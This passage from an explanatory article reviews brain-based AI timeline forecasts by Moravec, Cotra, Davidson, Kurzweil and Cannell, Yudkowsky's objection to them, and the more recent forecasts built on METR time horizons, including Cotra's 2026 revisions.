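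John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch's figures and got a date of 2030. The brain-based requirement therefore fits many current expectations once the growth rates are corrected. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a good method or good luck, according to Astral Codex Ten, and nobody can know until such an AI exists.

Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, mainly because she had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world. Her estimate of the brain had little to do with the change. DeepMind's Chinchilla work, from the same year, shows how the brain anchor could mislead. It found that a model of a given size should train on more data than researchers had thought. Cotra's method set the model's size based on the brain, so needing more data made the forecast date later. But the same finding let companies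 train a better model with the same amount of computation, which one would expect to make the date earlier.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the record since

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to forecasts like Moravec's, and to Cotra's anchors, on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation an AI needs. He also expected AI to arrive before 2050, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first.

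The retrospective gives Yudkowsky a mixed score. Deep learning has produced results quickly without the kind of new paradigm he seemed to expect, and progress has been smoother and easier to measure than his argument suggested. But his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks right. The main exception to the smooth trend is that models began to improve faster around 2024, when companies trained them to reason at length before answering. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change is too small to count as a new paradigm. It still at least partly supports his argument, because Cotra's forecast did not measure this way of improving models.

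Other forecasts have used the brain's operations per second and reached very different dates, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts.

| Forecast | Quantity taken from the brain | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | operations per second | 2010 |
| Moravec, 1999 | operations per second | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, about 2000 | operations per second | late 2020s |
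| Cotra, 2020 | computation to train a brain-like system, with other anchors | about 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | the same training requirement as Cotra | 2043 |

Moravec's two forecasts, 2010 and 2040, are 30 years apart, though both rest on the same kind of comparison. Kurzweil and Legg used it in far less detail than Cotra and named dates closer to what many forecasters now expect. If those dates turn out to be right, it will be hard to give the brain estimate credit, since the same approach also produced Moravec's dates.

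Cannell predicted in *Brain Efficiency* that matching people on benchmarks would probably take a model with slightly more than 10^14 parameters. Mistral Large 4 performs at expert level on some tests with about a hundredth as many, so the prediction looks much too high, at least for skills that benchmarks measure. His prediction that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people was more accurate. The comparison of Chinchilla with a 25-year-old gave a ratio of nearly 4,000.

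None of the forecasts in the table used heat, connection density or transmission delay to set a date. Energy and hardware affected the dates only through the price of computing. Including them this way helped, since Cotra's projections of spending and price were among the best parts of her model. Cannell used energy directly to predict how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, which nobody can test yet.

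Some newer forecasts don't use the brain at all. The AI Futures Project bases its estimate of the computation needed to automate coding on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has also changed her approach. In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year in Planned Obsolescence, basing them on time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue. She expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, and gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by then. Her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she put at about $17 billion but which reached $30.5 billion.

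About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her prediction for time horizons already looked much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. She now guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She noticed this error within weeks, whereas the one in her brain-based forecast took years to become clear.
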